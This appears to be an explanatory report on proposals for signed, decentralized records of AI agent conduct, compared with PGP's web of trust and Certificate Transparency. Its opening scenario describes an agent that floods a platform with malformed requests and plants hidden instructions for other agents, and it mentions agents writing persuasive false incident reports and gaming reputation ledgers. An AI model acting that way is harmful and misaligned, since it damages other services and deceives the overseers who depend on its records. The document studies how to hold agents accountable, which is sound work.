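# Decentralized attestation of AI agent conduct and why earlier webs of trust failed

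## What a signed record of an agent's conduct can and cannot prove

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions outside the chat window, such as buying goods, sending email, changing code or hiring other agents. One task may involve several companies' systems, and each company logs only what happens on its own side. Decentralized attestation is a proposed remedy. An attestation is a signed statement by one party that something is true of an agent, a machine, a person or an event. The people who run agents, the services that agents use and, in some versions, the agents themselves would sign statements about what happened, and anyone could check the signatures without going through a central authority. Engineers have built similar systems for encryption keys, websites and telephone calls, with mixed results.

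Suppose firm A runs an agent that shops and makes bookings for A's customers. The agent starts flooding sellers on platform B with malformed requests and posting messages that contain hidden instructions for other companies' agents. B's staff cut off its access. A week later, the agent applies for an account on platform C. A is the operator, the organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it. C is the relying party, which must make a decision based on other people's attestations.

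*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case and points out that B can do little alone. B can revoke the agent's login token and block its internet address, but neither step keeps the agent out of services it has not yet visited, and a token from B does not help C recognize the agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls the general condition "cross-organisational opacity", meaning that each organization's logs, identity checks and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless somebody builds a link.

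C would first want to know whether the applicant is the agent that B expelled. C would also want to know who runs the agent, what exactly it did, and whether A ordered that, failed to prevent it, or fell victim to an attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read (a prompt injection). Finally, C would want to know what A has changed since.

Nobody is well placed to answer all of this. A holds the fullest log and has the most to lose by sharing it. B saw the damage but not the instructions behind it, and B may be A's competitor or may not want to reveal that its defenses failed. The agent could carry references from earlier dealings, but A controls the agent and can choose which ones it shows. The company that hosts the agent often cannot see the effects of the agent's actions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that whoever deploys an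 agent does not observe how its messages affect someone else's agent. They want the other parties to an interaction to file incident reports, but they expect difficulties because companies fear for their reputations and agents are getting better at writing persuasive false reports.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

All of these schemes rely on digital signatures. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies how they work. A signer's software generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a record, the software usually first runs the text through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a given hash,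 or two texts with the same hash. The software then computes the signature from the hash and the private key.

To check B's signature, C's software hashes the text it received and tests the result against the signature and B's public key. If B signed a record of 4,000 malformed requests and A passes it on with the number changed to 40, the hash changes and the test fails. B can also use a hash without a signature: it can publish the hash of a long log today, keep the log private, and show an investigator next year that nobody has altered it since.

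This arithmetic does not tie the public key to B. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim, in NIST's example, to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, which states that a particular key belongs to a particular owner and is signed by a certification authority, a party trusted to check this. A certificate is itself an attestation, so C now depends on the authority's care as well as B's. The authority has to check both the applicant's name and that the applicant holds the matching private key. Otherwise, a dishonest applicant can attach its own name to a key that someone else uses and take credit for that party's messages. An operator with a bad history could use this method to claim another operator's good one.

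A valid signature proves that someone holding B's private key signed exactly this text. The signer may not be B, because thieves steal keys and firms share credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs present to each other. If A shares its signing keys in the same way, a signature shows that something at A signed, but not which agent.

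The signature does not prove that the text is true. Several agent proposals reuse the World Wide Web Consortium's standard format for signed statements. That standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Reid and colleagues likewise write that a participant's signature on its own log "does not prove the action happened"; the signature shows only that the participant committed itself to that account. The signature also does not prove the date, since B can write any date into the text.

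C can still show B's signed statement to a court as evidence that B made it, and B cannot easily deny having done so. NIST calls this property non-repudiation. If the statement turns out to be false, A can prove who made it, which would not be possible with a rumor.

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues list what C must establish before trusting an agent's ID, namely that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed author wrote it, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the author is trustworthy. Signatures address the first two conditions. Tying the ID to the agent requires further mechanisms, and the paper sets aside trust in the author as a social question. It also distinguishes accuracy from verifiability.

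### Operator, software, conduct and verdict

Suppose A's agent arrives at C with a badge that reads "verified". The badge could refer to who operates the agent, which software it runs, what it did, or whether what it did was acceptable. Only the last two concern conduct, and C could have perfect proof of the first two without learning that anything happened on B.

Chan and colleagues (2025) compare the claim about the operator to a license plate. It gives a victim someone to pursue, and the operator's name need not be public if a trusted intermediary holds it. It also reveals when a few people are behind many agents. Reid and colleagues recount that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But a firm with impeccable credentials can still run a badly behaved agent.

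An agent's "software" can mean three things, which Otsuka and colleagues distinguish: the trained model, the agent that someone configures from it with instructions and tools, and the process running at this moment. They write that a credential for the process "authenticates the container and not the content". Remote attestation, a hardware-signed proof of which software a distant machine is running, can make the identification much firmer, but it doesn't establish how the software will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026) similarly concluded in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

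A claim about conduct needs a signed record, or attestation, of a particular action, including what the agent did, when, and on whose behalf. B can sign for the 4,000 requests because its servers received them, but it cannot sign for the instruction that triggered them. A can sign for that instruction, but nobody outside A can easily check that it is the real one. An investigator needs both records and a common way to identify the agent in them.

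Longer chains of delegation make conduct harder to prove. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers an agent that hires a second agent, which hires a third. The middle agent checks its subcontractor's work, signs a summary (task completed, quality score 0.87, five GPU-hours used) and passes it up. The original client never observes the subcontractor, so it relies on the middle agent's skill at monitoring. The paper proposes that a trusted third party certify how the middle agent monitors. That may well be sensible, but it brings back the kind of authority that decentralized schemes were meant to avoid.

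Whether the conduct was acceptable depends on whose rule applies. A rate of requests that breaches B's terms may be ordinary traffic at C. Shared forms don't fully solve this, because a field labeled "authorised" can mean different things in two companies, as Reid and colleagues observe. Fault is even harder to establish. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a reliable agent that faithfully carries out a malicious customer's orders and gets the bad reputation itself. If B signs the words "abusive agent", C learns only B's opinion. C would do better to get the facts from B and apply its own rule. Sporny and colleagues likewise leave each verifier to apply its own policy before relying on a claim.

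### Central, federated and permissionless systems

In a central system, one body signs or decides who may sign. In a federated system, a known set of organizations signs under common rules. In a permissionless system, anyone who can generate a key pair may sign. Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments similarly, by whether one organization governs all the agents, several share a framework, or nobody governs the whole system.

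If one registry licensed every agent, C could look up A's agent there, and the registry could remove it. But everyone would depend on the registry's honesty and diligence, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that central registries of agents are unlikely to scale. A federation divides the work among its members. If B and C both belong to one, C knows the name on B's complaint and knows that B has standing to lose. If A hasn't joined, the members first need a way to name its agent.

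Permissionless systems can admit agents that individuals run on their own machines, to which commercial platforms have little reason to issue credentials. But these systems also let anyone create a new key at almost no cost. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can behave badly and then present itself as a different agent at the next service, or register Sybil identities (many apparent participants under one party's control) and have them praise it. They consider the standards for decentralized identifiers mature, but agents still lack a widely trusted issuer of credentials.

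### Early proposals for agent IDs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, so that an investigator could trace an action to an agent and then to its user, developer and deployer. A few months later, Chan and colleagues developed the identifier proposal further, using aircraft tail numbers as their model. A regulator can use a tail number to look up a particular plane's incidents and maintenance. An agent's ID would likewise consist of an identifier and attributes, which could include past incidents.

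The recommendations were that services should experiment with IDs where agents move money or contact people, but keep admitting agents without them. The design also had a gap that matters for A and C. It attaches the ID to an instance, roughly one user's continuous session with a system, and a user can copy the contents of an old session into a new one. A could therefore restart its agent and get a new ID with no record of the earlier incidents.

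In 2025 Chan and colleagues separated two functions that the ID had combined. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, and certification makes claims about the agent's properties or behavior. The ID is the container that carries both. In these early designs, the companies that deploy agents would usually issue the IDs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* goes further toward decentralization. One option it describes is an unalterable ledger of every task an agent completes, which an agent could game by accepting only easy tasks. Another is a web of trust, in which agents vouch for one another by issuing signed credentials for specific skills, and an agent's reputation is its portfolio of these credentials. A client would learn more from a portfolio than from a single score, but it is unclear what would stop an agent from filling one with easy credentials or credentials from friendly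 agents. The paper's own example of a valuable credential comes from a reputable industry consortium rather than a stranger.

### Five questions for any system of signed statements

1. Who signs? A's statement about its own agent, B's statement about a former customer and a paid auditor's statement about a client all deserve different weight. It also matters what each of them was in a position to see.

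2. Who checks? Any computer can verify a signature. Comparing the statement with the event takes access and effort, and somebody has to want to do it. Somebody also has to look for statements that should not exist at all, which is easier if signers must publish them in a transparency log, a public list built so that outsiders can detect any removal or alteration.

3. What does a false statement cost its signer? TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy policies of websites, often made no checks whatsoever, and one study found that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without, according to Chan and colleagues. Those certificates could have carried flawless signatures. Where a signer can discard its key and start again, the cost may be close to zero.

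4. What is missing from the record? In the web consortium's format the holder of a credential decides what to show, so A's agent can present nine compliments and leave out the complaint. Some gaps exist for good reasons. Flanagan worries that identifiers which let services recognize an agent will also let them piece together the life of the person behind it: the medical condition, the job search that an employer should not hear about. C's wish to recognize the agent from B runs straight into this.

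5. How does a signer withdraw a statement? B may learn that it accused the wrong agent, or A that a thief has its key. Revocation means withdrawing a key, certificate or attestation before it expires, and it works only if the news reaches everyone who might still rely on the original. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation. The agent checked its authority once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit.

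## PGP's web of trust: people vouching for each other's keys

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) is a program for encrypting and signing email, published by Phil Zimmermann in 1991. Its users needed to know whose key they were looking at, and no certification authority existed to tell them. *The Evolution of PGP's Web of Trust*, by Zimmermann and Callas, describes the problem as connecting people who have never met and so have never had the chance to exchange keys. PGP let users vouch for each other's keys by signing them, and its software inferred trust along the chains of signatures. This arrangement soon became known as the web of trust. Anyone could sign anyone else's key without permission. The message format later became an open standard, OpenPGP, and most programs that use the standard came to depend on a free implementation called GnuPG, according to Halpin (2020), in *SoK: Why Johnny Can't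 Fix PGP Standardization*.

### How key signing works

A PGP key carries a user ID, normally a name and an email address, which its owner simply types in. To vouch for the key, a second person meets the owner, checks that the name is right, and compares the key's fingerprint (a short hash of the key) with the one the owner reads out. The second person then signs the key and user ID together, creating a certificate without a certification authority.

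Keyservers are public directories of keys and the signatures attached to them. Robert Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's FAQ, gives a real example. He and his friend John Hawley have checked each other's keys in person, and Hawley has done the same with H. Peter Anvin. If Hansen wants to write to Anvin, a keyserver may offer several keys in Anvin's name, some possibly forged, and Hansen picks the one Hawley signed. Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, stresses that a key's presence on a keyserver is not evidence that it is genuine.

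Hansen relies on two separate judgments here, first that a certain key is Hawley's and second that Hawley checks carefully before signing. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, call the second judgment introducer trust. Users publish the first judgment when they sign a key, but they set introducer trust by hand for each person, and it stays on their own computers.

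GnuPG's classic rule combines the two. It treats a key as valid if the user signed it personally, if one fully trusted introducer signed it, or if three marginally trusted introducers did. The introducers' own keys must be valid too, and the chain back to the user may not exceed five steps. (Early PGP asked for only two marginal introducers and a depth of four, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, a web page from the 1990s.)

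Suppose Alice has met Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva and signed their keys. She trusts Ben fully as an introducer and the other three marginally. The rule then gives these results:

| Key in question | Who signed it | Alice's trust in the signers | Valid for Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's | Ben | full | yes |
| Grace's | Carla, Dan | marginal | no, one short |
| Grace's, a month later | Carla, Dan, Eva | marginal | yes |
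| Hugo's | Frank | never set | no |
| Hugo's, after Alice decides to trust Frank fully | Frank | full | yes |
| A forged key in Hugo's name | 1,000 keys that Mallory made | never set | no |

Even after GnuPG accepts that a key belongs to Frank, it ignores his signature on Hugo's key until Alice says that she trusts Frank to vouch for others. The same rule protects her if Mallory creates a thousand Sybil identities, because Alice has not set a trust value for any of them. Ulrich and colleagues consider a large attack of this kind unlikely because people rarely assign trust to strangers by hand.

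The rule protects much less against carelessness. If Ben signs a false key in Frank's name, Alice's software accepts it at once. Requiring three marginal signers gives better protection only if they make their mistakes independently, which isn't the case when three friends glance at the same forged passport at the same meeting.

### What users did with it

The best-known experiment on PGP tested whether people could sign and encrypt an email, a more basic task than vouching for keys. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave twelve experienced email users 90 minutes with PGP 5.0, which its makers advertised as accessible to novices. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five team members. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Seven encrypted the message with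 their own public keys, so the team could not read it, and one generated a new key pair for every team member.

Whitten and Tygar deliberately left signing other people's keys out of the minimum they expected of users, so the one-in-three success rate does not measure the web of trust. Another of their results is more relevant. Eight participants fetched the team's keys from a keyserver, and only three of them wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine. One noticed that the campaign manager had signed them all and took that as sufficient evidence, which is how the system is meant to work. None of the three used the labels that PGP displayed for this purpose. PGP called the first of Hansen's two judgments "validity" and the second "trust". Whitten and Tygar worried that users would interpret both words in their own way and not realize that the software calculated one from the other.

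*Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (Sheng, Broderick and colleagues, 2006) did include key verification in its pilot test of PGP 9 with six novices. No participant verified the keys, and four could not sign a key. They clicked "verify" without understanding that PGP users verify a key by signing it. Nobody managed to encrypt a message either, because PGP 9 was supposed to encrypt in the background and did not show beforehand whether it would.

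Nine years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They asked ten pairs of friends, all students, to exchange tax details from separate rooms. Only one pair succeeded, after 45 minutes, and it was the only pair with a member who had already learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs repeated the 1999 mistake of encrypting with the sender's own key. One participant worked around the problem by emailing a friend the private key and its password. Participants gave Mailvelope an average score of 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, equivalent to an F grade.

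All three samples were small and consisted mostly of beginners, so the results are weak evidence about practiced users. Still, three different programs over sixteen years produced similar confusion, which makes it hard to blame one bad screen design. Whitten and Tygar thought that security software needed its own kind of interface design. The security researcher Simson Garfinkel, cited by Sheng and colleagues, instead attributed the trouble to PGP's underlying model of key certification. If Garfinkel is right, a better interface has to take the vouching away from the user. WhatsApp and Signal did roughly that. They encrypt automatically for more than a billion people and mostly rely on trust on first use, where the software accepts the first key it receives for a contact and gives a warning if the key later changes.

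### The key-signing party and the unofficial passport

Debian, a volunteer project of roughly a thousand people that produces a Linux operating system, needed the web of trust because its developers work across the world and identify themselves to the project by their keys. Its members also understood the cryptography well. They held key-signing parties at their conferences to create many signatures quickly.

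Gunnar Wolf, a Debian developer, describes a keysigning party in *What defines an identity?* (2014). At Debian's 2005 conference in Finland, more than 200 people stood in a ring, each with a passport and a printed list of key fingerprints, and moved along so that everyone could check everyone else. It took over two hours. By the end, Wolf writes, nobody was checking anything, and each person assumed that someone else would raise the alarm.

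The next year's party took place on 19 May 2006 in Oaxtepec, Mexico, according to Debian's announcement, *Debconf6 Keysigning Party* (2006). Partway through, Martin Krafft began showing people an identity card from the Transnational Republic, which is not a state. The card bore Krafft's real name. In a message to Debian's mailing lists a few days later, Krafft (2006) reported that about one person in ten had questioned the card, and that the results had been similar at two earlier events.

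That figure is uncertain, because Krafft had not planned the experiment and many of those present had known Krafft for years and did not need to see a card. One participant also objected that he had silently noted which keys he would not sign, so a lack of protest did not always mean a signature. Krafft accepted the point but replied that many people never get around to sending their signatures after a party, so counting signatures would distort the result in the other direction. Still, if roughly half of the ring accepted a document from a country that does not exist, a signature from such a party was weak evidence that anyone had checked an identity.

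The quarrel that followed showed that Debian's developers disagreed about what a signature meant. Manoj Srivastava, who had exposed the trick, accused Krafft of bad faith. Steve Langasek blamed the nine in ten, because a signer who can't be relied on to check an ID "add[s] no value at all" to the web. Krafft held that a signature should express familiarity with a person and that Debian had little use for legal names anyway. The project needed to know that all the work under one key came from the same person. (C similarly needs to know whether the applicant is the agent that B expelled.) A PGP signature can record how sure the signer is, but Alice cannot tell from it whether Ben glanced at Frank's passport or has worked with him for years.

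Debian eventually changed its key-signing parties so that people talk to each other more and don't have to sign everyone's key. Its instructions to developers forbid signing the key of anyone they haven't met in person. Debian was still organizing a key-signing party for its 2025 conference.

### How much of the web was connected

Vouching helps Alice only if a chain of signatures leads from her key to the one she needs. To see how often such chains exist, Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the keyservers' whole database as of December 2009 and treated it as a graph, with keys as points and signatures as arrows between them.

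The database held about 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 were valid keys that had given or received a valid signature. The largest set in which every key could reach every other had about 45,000 members, which was 14 percent of the signed keys and under 2 percent of all keys on the servers. *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* had put the equivalent set at 3,100 keys in the 1990s. Despite this growth, most people who uploaded a key never became part of the set.

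The 2 percent figure probably makes the web of trust look somewhat worse than it was. Keyservers never deleted anything, so the database was full of expired keys and people's first experiments, and many users had more than one key. Some keys outside the core could still be useful, because a member of the core could follow signatures to roughly 92,000 of them.

Even inside the core, the average distance between two keys was about six steps, one more than GnuPG's limit. The best-placed key could reach some 40,000 others within five steps, but three quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500. Both counts are upper bounds, because introducer trust is private and the researchers had to assume that every signer on a path was trusted. Most keys had only one or two signatures, too few for the rule about three marginal introducers, so their owners depended on somebody fully trusting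 a single signer.

The core was at least robust to losing keys. Ulrich and colleagues had to remove 14,000 keys at random, or the 5,000 best-connected ones, to cut it in half. They concluded that the web probably worked well within small groups of people who sign keys often, which is a much more modest use than connecting strangers across the internet.

### The flooding of June 2019

In the last week of June 2019 somebody attacked the keys of Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two well-known members of the PGP community, without breaking any cryptography. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona (2024), in *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network*, and Hansen explain the method, which works as follows:

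1. The attacker generates thousands of throwaway keys, a matter of minutes on a modern computer.
2. The attacker signs the victim's public key with each of them. This requires no permission from the victim, and the OpenPGP standard sets no limit on how many signatures a key may carry.
3. The attacker uploads the result to one keyserver, which does not ask who is uploading or whether the signers exist.
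4. The keyservers regularly compare their directories, and each copies whatever it lacks, so the signatures soon reach all of them. Nobody can take them off again. Even a signer who revokes a signature only adds a second one that cancels the first.
5. Somebody who corresponds with the victim refreshes their collection of keys. GnuPG downloads the swollen key, tries to process it and stalls.

A signature normally adds about 500 bytes to a key. Kahn Gillmor (2019), in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 bogus signatures on his own key, totaling 17 megabytes, and Hansen's key had nearly 150,000. Checking Kahn Gillmor's signature on a piece of software, which usually takes well under a second, now took 145 seconds of processor time. The damage also spread through the web of trust, because anyone who wanted to verify Hansen's signature on another person's key had to load Hansen's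 key first.

None of the false signatures would have counted as evidence in Alice's software, since she trusted none of the signers. The attacker exploited the time it took to read them. Victims could not easily switch to new keys, because a new key has no signatures, and the attacker could flood it again as soon as it had some. In a second post, *Community Impact of OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Kahn Gillmor says that the people who suffered were the ones who followed good practice and refreshed their keys regularly. At least half a dozen of his acquaintances lost hours of work, though no secrets leaked.

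In the early 1990s, with Hansen present, the PGP community decided that keyservers would never delete anything. People feared that a repressive government would force a keyserver's operator to replace a dissident's key with a false one. If every server kept all its data and compared it with the data on other servers, they could detect the change and restore the real key. This design guarded against censorship, but it also let anyone add data that nobody could remove, a weakness the community had known about for over a decade. The inventor of the servers' synchronization method had written the software as a demonstration for a doctoral thesis, and no one felt qualified to overhaul it. No central authority could order an upgrade. Careful operators could not solve the problem by refusing oversized keys, because a single permissive server would let those keys back into the whole network, as Gallagher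 (2019) explained in the mailing-list discussion of the attack.

GnuPG's developers acted within two weeks. On 9 July, Koch (2019) announced in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers* that the program would by default ignore all signatures by other people on keys it fetched from keyservers. In a note on the change, preserved in Arch Linux's copy of the patch, Koch acknowledged that this made keyservers unusable for getting keys for the web of trust. A day after the release, Schwartz (2019) reported that it had broken the package manager of Arch Linux, another operating system that relied on such signatures. A new keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, publishes a name and address only after the owner of the address confirms them by email. It doesn't distribute third-party signatures at all, so users who find keys there have to get any vouching elsewhere.

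Wolf and Ortega-Arjona propose a way to keep the vouching. Ben would send Frank his signature on Frank's key, Frank would countersign it, and keyservers would discard any signature on the key that Frank had not approved. The researchers built a test network of five servers and 500 keys and report that the scheme stops the flooding. At worst, an attacker could still fill Frank's mailbox with requests.

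This works well for PGP, where every signature is a favor to the key's owner, but it would work badly for records of conduct. If A had to approve each statement about its agent before it was published, B's complaint about the 4,000 malformed requests would never appear. A system that accepts unwelcome statements needs some other way to keep out junk, such as limiting who may write or charging for each entry.

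### The Linux kernel's small web

One web of trust has lasted, that of the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, who use PGP keys to sign the code they pass to one another. Attackers broke into the project's servers at kernel.org in 2011, and since then the administrators have assumed that any machine could be compromised at any time. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* gives the principle that trust belongs with the developers and never with the infrastructure.

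A newcomer needs signatures from two other kernel developers to join, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, a branch of the Linux Foundation, which supports the project. Developers vouch for each other, but one person, Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation, maintains all the keys by hand in a single repository. That repository replaced the keyservers after most of them had gone offline. Debian uses a similar system, and Wolf and Ortega-Arjona counted 909 keys in its curated collection. A curator can notice an odd submission in a collection that small, and would reject a flood of 50,000 signatures at first look.

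During the 2019 attack, someone on the GnuPG mailing list asked whether flooding could halt work on the kernel. Ryabitsev (2019) doubted it, because hardly anyone on the kernel side refreshed their keys from the keyservers. Hansen replied in the same discussion that kernel developers are technically skilled, close-knit and largely self-sufficient. Both explanations rest on the community and its habits rather than on anything in PGP. Not refreshing also carries some risk, since refreshing is how a user learns that someone has withdrawn a key.

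The web needs constant upkeep. Kleine-König warns in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* that many long-established signatures between kernel developers depend on SHA-1, an old hash function that GnuPG no longer considers secure. Links in the web can therefore disappear even when the signers still vouch for each other's keys. To restore them, people have to meet and sign again, and Kleine-König advertised a signing session at a conference in Nice. The problem must be far larger outside the kernel, because almost nine in ten of the signatures in the core that Ulrich and colleagues measured used SHA-1.

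Even in this favorable setting, Ryabitsev's guide says very few people understand how the web of trust works. It recommends combining it with trust on first use, and tells newcomers to fetch developers' keys from kernel.org over an ordinary secure web connection, which relies on the certification authorities that PGP was designed to avoid.

### The Linux Foundation's replacement

The Linux Foundation wants to replace the Linux kernel's PGP web of trust. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a better way to establish that contributors are real people with real relationships, after a developer using an invented identity had put a backdoor in the widely used xz software. LF Decentralized Trust identifies two problems with the current web. First, it works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, but some people have reason to keep their relationships private. Second,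 manual signing and curation may suit the kernel but not tens of thousands of other projects.

Each participant in the new design has a decentralized identifier, a name in a standard format that needs no central database. The identifier leads to a document listing the participant's current keys. A developer who replaces a key updates the document but keeps the identifier and the relationships attached to it. This would have saved Hansen and Kahn Gillmor from losing all the signatures on their old keys.

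Two developers who know each other then exchange relationship credentials, which are signed statements that the relationship exists. They use a separate pair of identifiers for each relationship so that outsiders can't assemble the whole graph. A community such as the kernel project can issue membership credentials, which a developer could also show to a different project. If the community makes sure that each person gets only one, the credential can serve as proof of personhood. Its holder can then show that they are a real and distinct person without giving a name, by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. Software agents issue, store and check these credentials on people's behalf. The OpenVTC package is meant to let a project set up its own community with little effort.

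The foundation's developers released early versions of the code in 2026 and tested credential exchange at a one-day conference, where 200 people formed over 650 connections with each other and more than 250 with AI agents. These numbers show that the app was easy to use, which is an improvement on Mailvelope. But a key-signing party with a faster app would produce the same numbers, because they don't measure how well people knew those they connected with.

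The plan was to have a version of the replacement for PGP ready for the kernel's maintainers to review in Prague on 8 October 2026. Reed, Gore and Montgomery were due to demonstrate a complete open-source implementation at a developers' conference in the same city the day before. Their abstract for *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (2026) describes the implementation as ready for kernel.org to adopt and PGP as the system the kernel uses today, so the replacement was still a proposal to the maintainers at that point.

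The new design still needs curation, because someone in each community has to decide who gets a membership credential and check that nobody gets more than one.

### Which of these failures would software agents remove?

If software handled the keys, most of the mistakes in the usability experiments would vanish. Software would not encrypt with the wrong key because of a confusing padlock icon, and it can follow chains of signatures, refresh keys and detect changes without anyone having to understand how. Messaging apps have already used automation to bring encryption to ordinary people, but they did it largely by dropping the vouching, so their success is not evidence that automated vouching works.

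The trouble at the key-signing parties came more from incentives. A careless signature did the signer no harm and pleased the recipient, while refusing was so awkward that at least one Debian developer kept his refusals to himself. An agent does not tire after two hours or mind being rude, but its operator decides how carefully it checks, and a careful check costs the operator money while the benefit goes to strangers. Agents would also make signing much quicker and easier. Each person in the Finnish ring had to stand in a room for an evening, whereas two agents could exchange a thousand endorsements in the time it takes to hand over one passport. The graph would become far better connected than the one Ulrich and colleagues measured, but each connection would probably mean less.

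Better software could repair parts of the design. A signed record can include what the signer saw, so C does not have to guess whether B's attestation rests on server logs or hearsay. Faster machines would make a flood of signatures easier to process, but they would help the attacker just as much. Someone would still have to decide who may write to the public record and who may delete from it.

Automation could weaken one of PGP's protections. Mallory's thousand keys fail against Alice because she decides by hand whose vouching counts, and she would never choose them. A company couldn't do that for millions of agents, so it would have to let software assign introducer trust, presumably based on past transactions or other agents' endorsements, both of which Mallory can manufacture.

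## Certificate Transparency: public logs that made false certificates visible

Web browsers have always relied on certification authorities (CAs) rather than a web of trust. Each browser comes with a list of CAs and accepts a website's certificate if any of them has signed it. This spares users the work that PGP requires, but any listed CA can vouch for any site, so one careless CA endangers everyone. Until 2013, outsiders also could not see everything a CA had signed. Certificate Transparency (CT) changed that by having CAs enter their certificates in public logs.

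### DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012) reconstructs the break-in that prompted the change. An intruder entered the outer network of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that signed certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but it missed one that covered every address under google.com.

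For weeks somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Browsers can check with a CA whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server received such requests about this one from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 percent of them Iranian. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), a post by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, recounts that DigiNotar kept the breach secret. The breach became public because someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, got a warning about the certificate and posted about it on a forum.

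Hoogstraaten and colleagues found 531 false certificates but could not say how many more there were. The intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out other false certificates. Some servers held serial numbers that matched no official record. DigiNotar no longer knew what it had signed, and Google had no way to learn that DigiNotar had signed a certificate in its name. As a result, nobody could rely on any DigiNotar certificate, even a genuine one.

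### How a log proves what it contains

CT logs are transparency logs, and several organizations run them independently of one another. Each log arranges its certificates in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses the whole list into one hash. With eight certificates the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
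      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of certificate 3, and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined. The same step repeats upward until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any certificate changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce the signed tree head.

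An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. To prove it for certificate 3, the operator only has to supply h4, h12 and h5678. The person checking then does the following:

1. Hash certificate 3 to get h3.
2. Join h3 with h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 with h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 with h5678, hash them, and compare the result with the root in the signed tree head.

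If certificate 3 were not in the tree, the operator would have to invent three values that lead to the signed root, which is not feasible with a sound hash function. Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes, 1,024 need ten, and 2³⁰, a little over a billion, need thirty. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, a thirty-hash proof takes up less than a kilobyte.

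A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose someone saved the tree head when the log had six certificates and the root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The checker hashes h1234 with h56 and confirms that the result matches the old root. The checker then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and confirms that the result matches the new root. Because both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, the log still contains the first six certificates, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted certificate 3, no set of hashes would fit both roots.

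Both proofs work equally well for a false certificate. The log's operator does not judge the certificates submitted, and the scheme depends on false ones being logged, where their victims can find them. A monitor reads the logs and looks for entries that should not be there. DigiNotar's certificate for google.com would have been very easy for a monitor to spot.

### The promise that browsers demand

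A browser has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to accept a certificate, but a log needs time to add one to its tree, so browsers accept a signed promise that the certificate will be logged. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final version, the precertificate, to several logs. Each returns a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, conventionally 24 hours. The CA normally embeds these timestamps in the finished certificate. The browser checks their signatures and rejects a certificate that has too few. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

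An operator can break the promise, but anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand the inclusion proof, and if the operator cannot provide one, the timestamp is evidence against the operator, as IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains. The timestamp also provides an outside party's confirmation that the certificate existed by a certain date, which the signer's own signature cannot provide.

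### Why it spread

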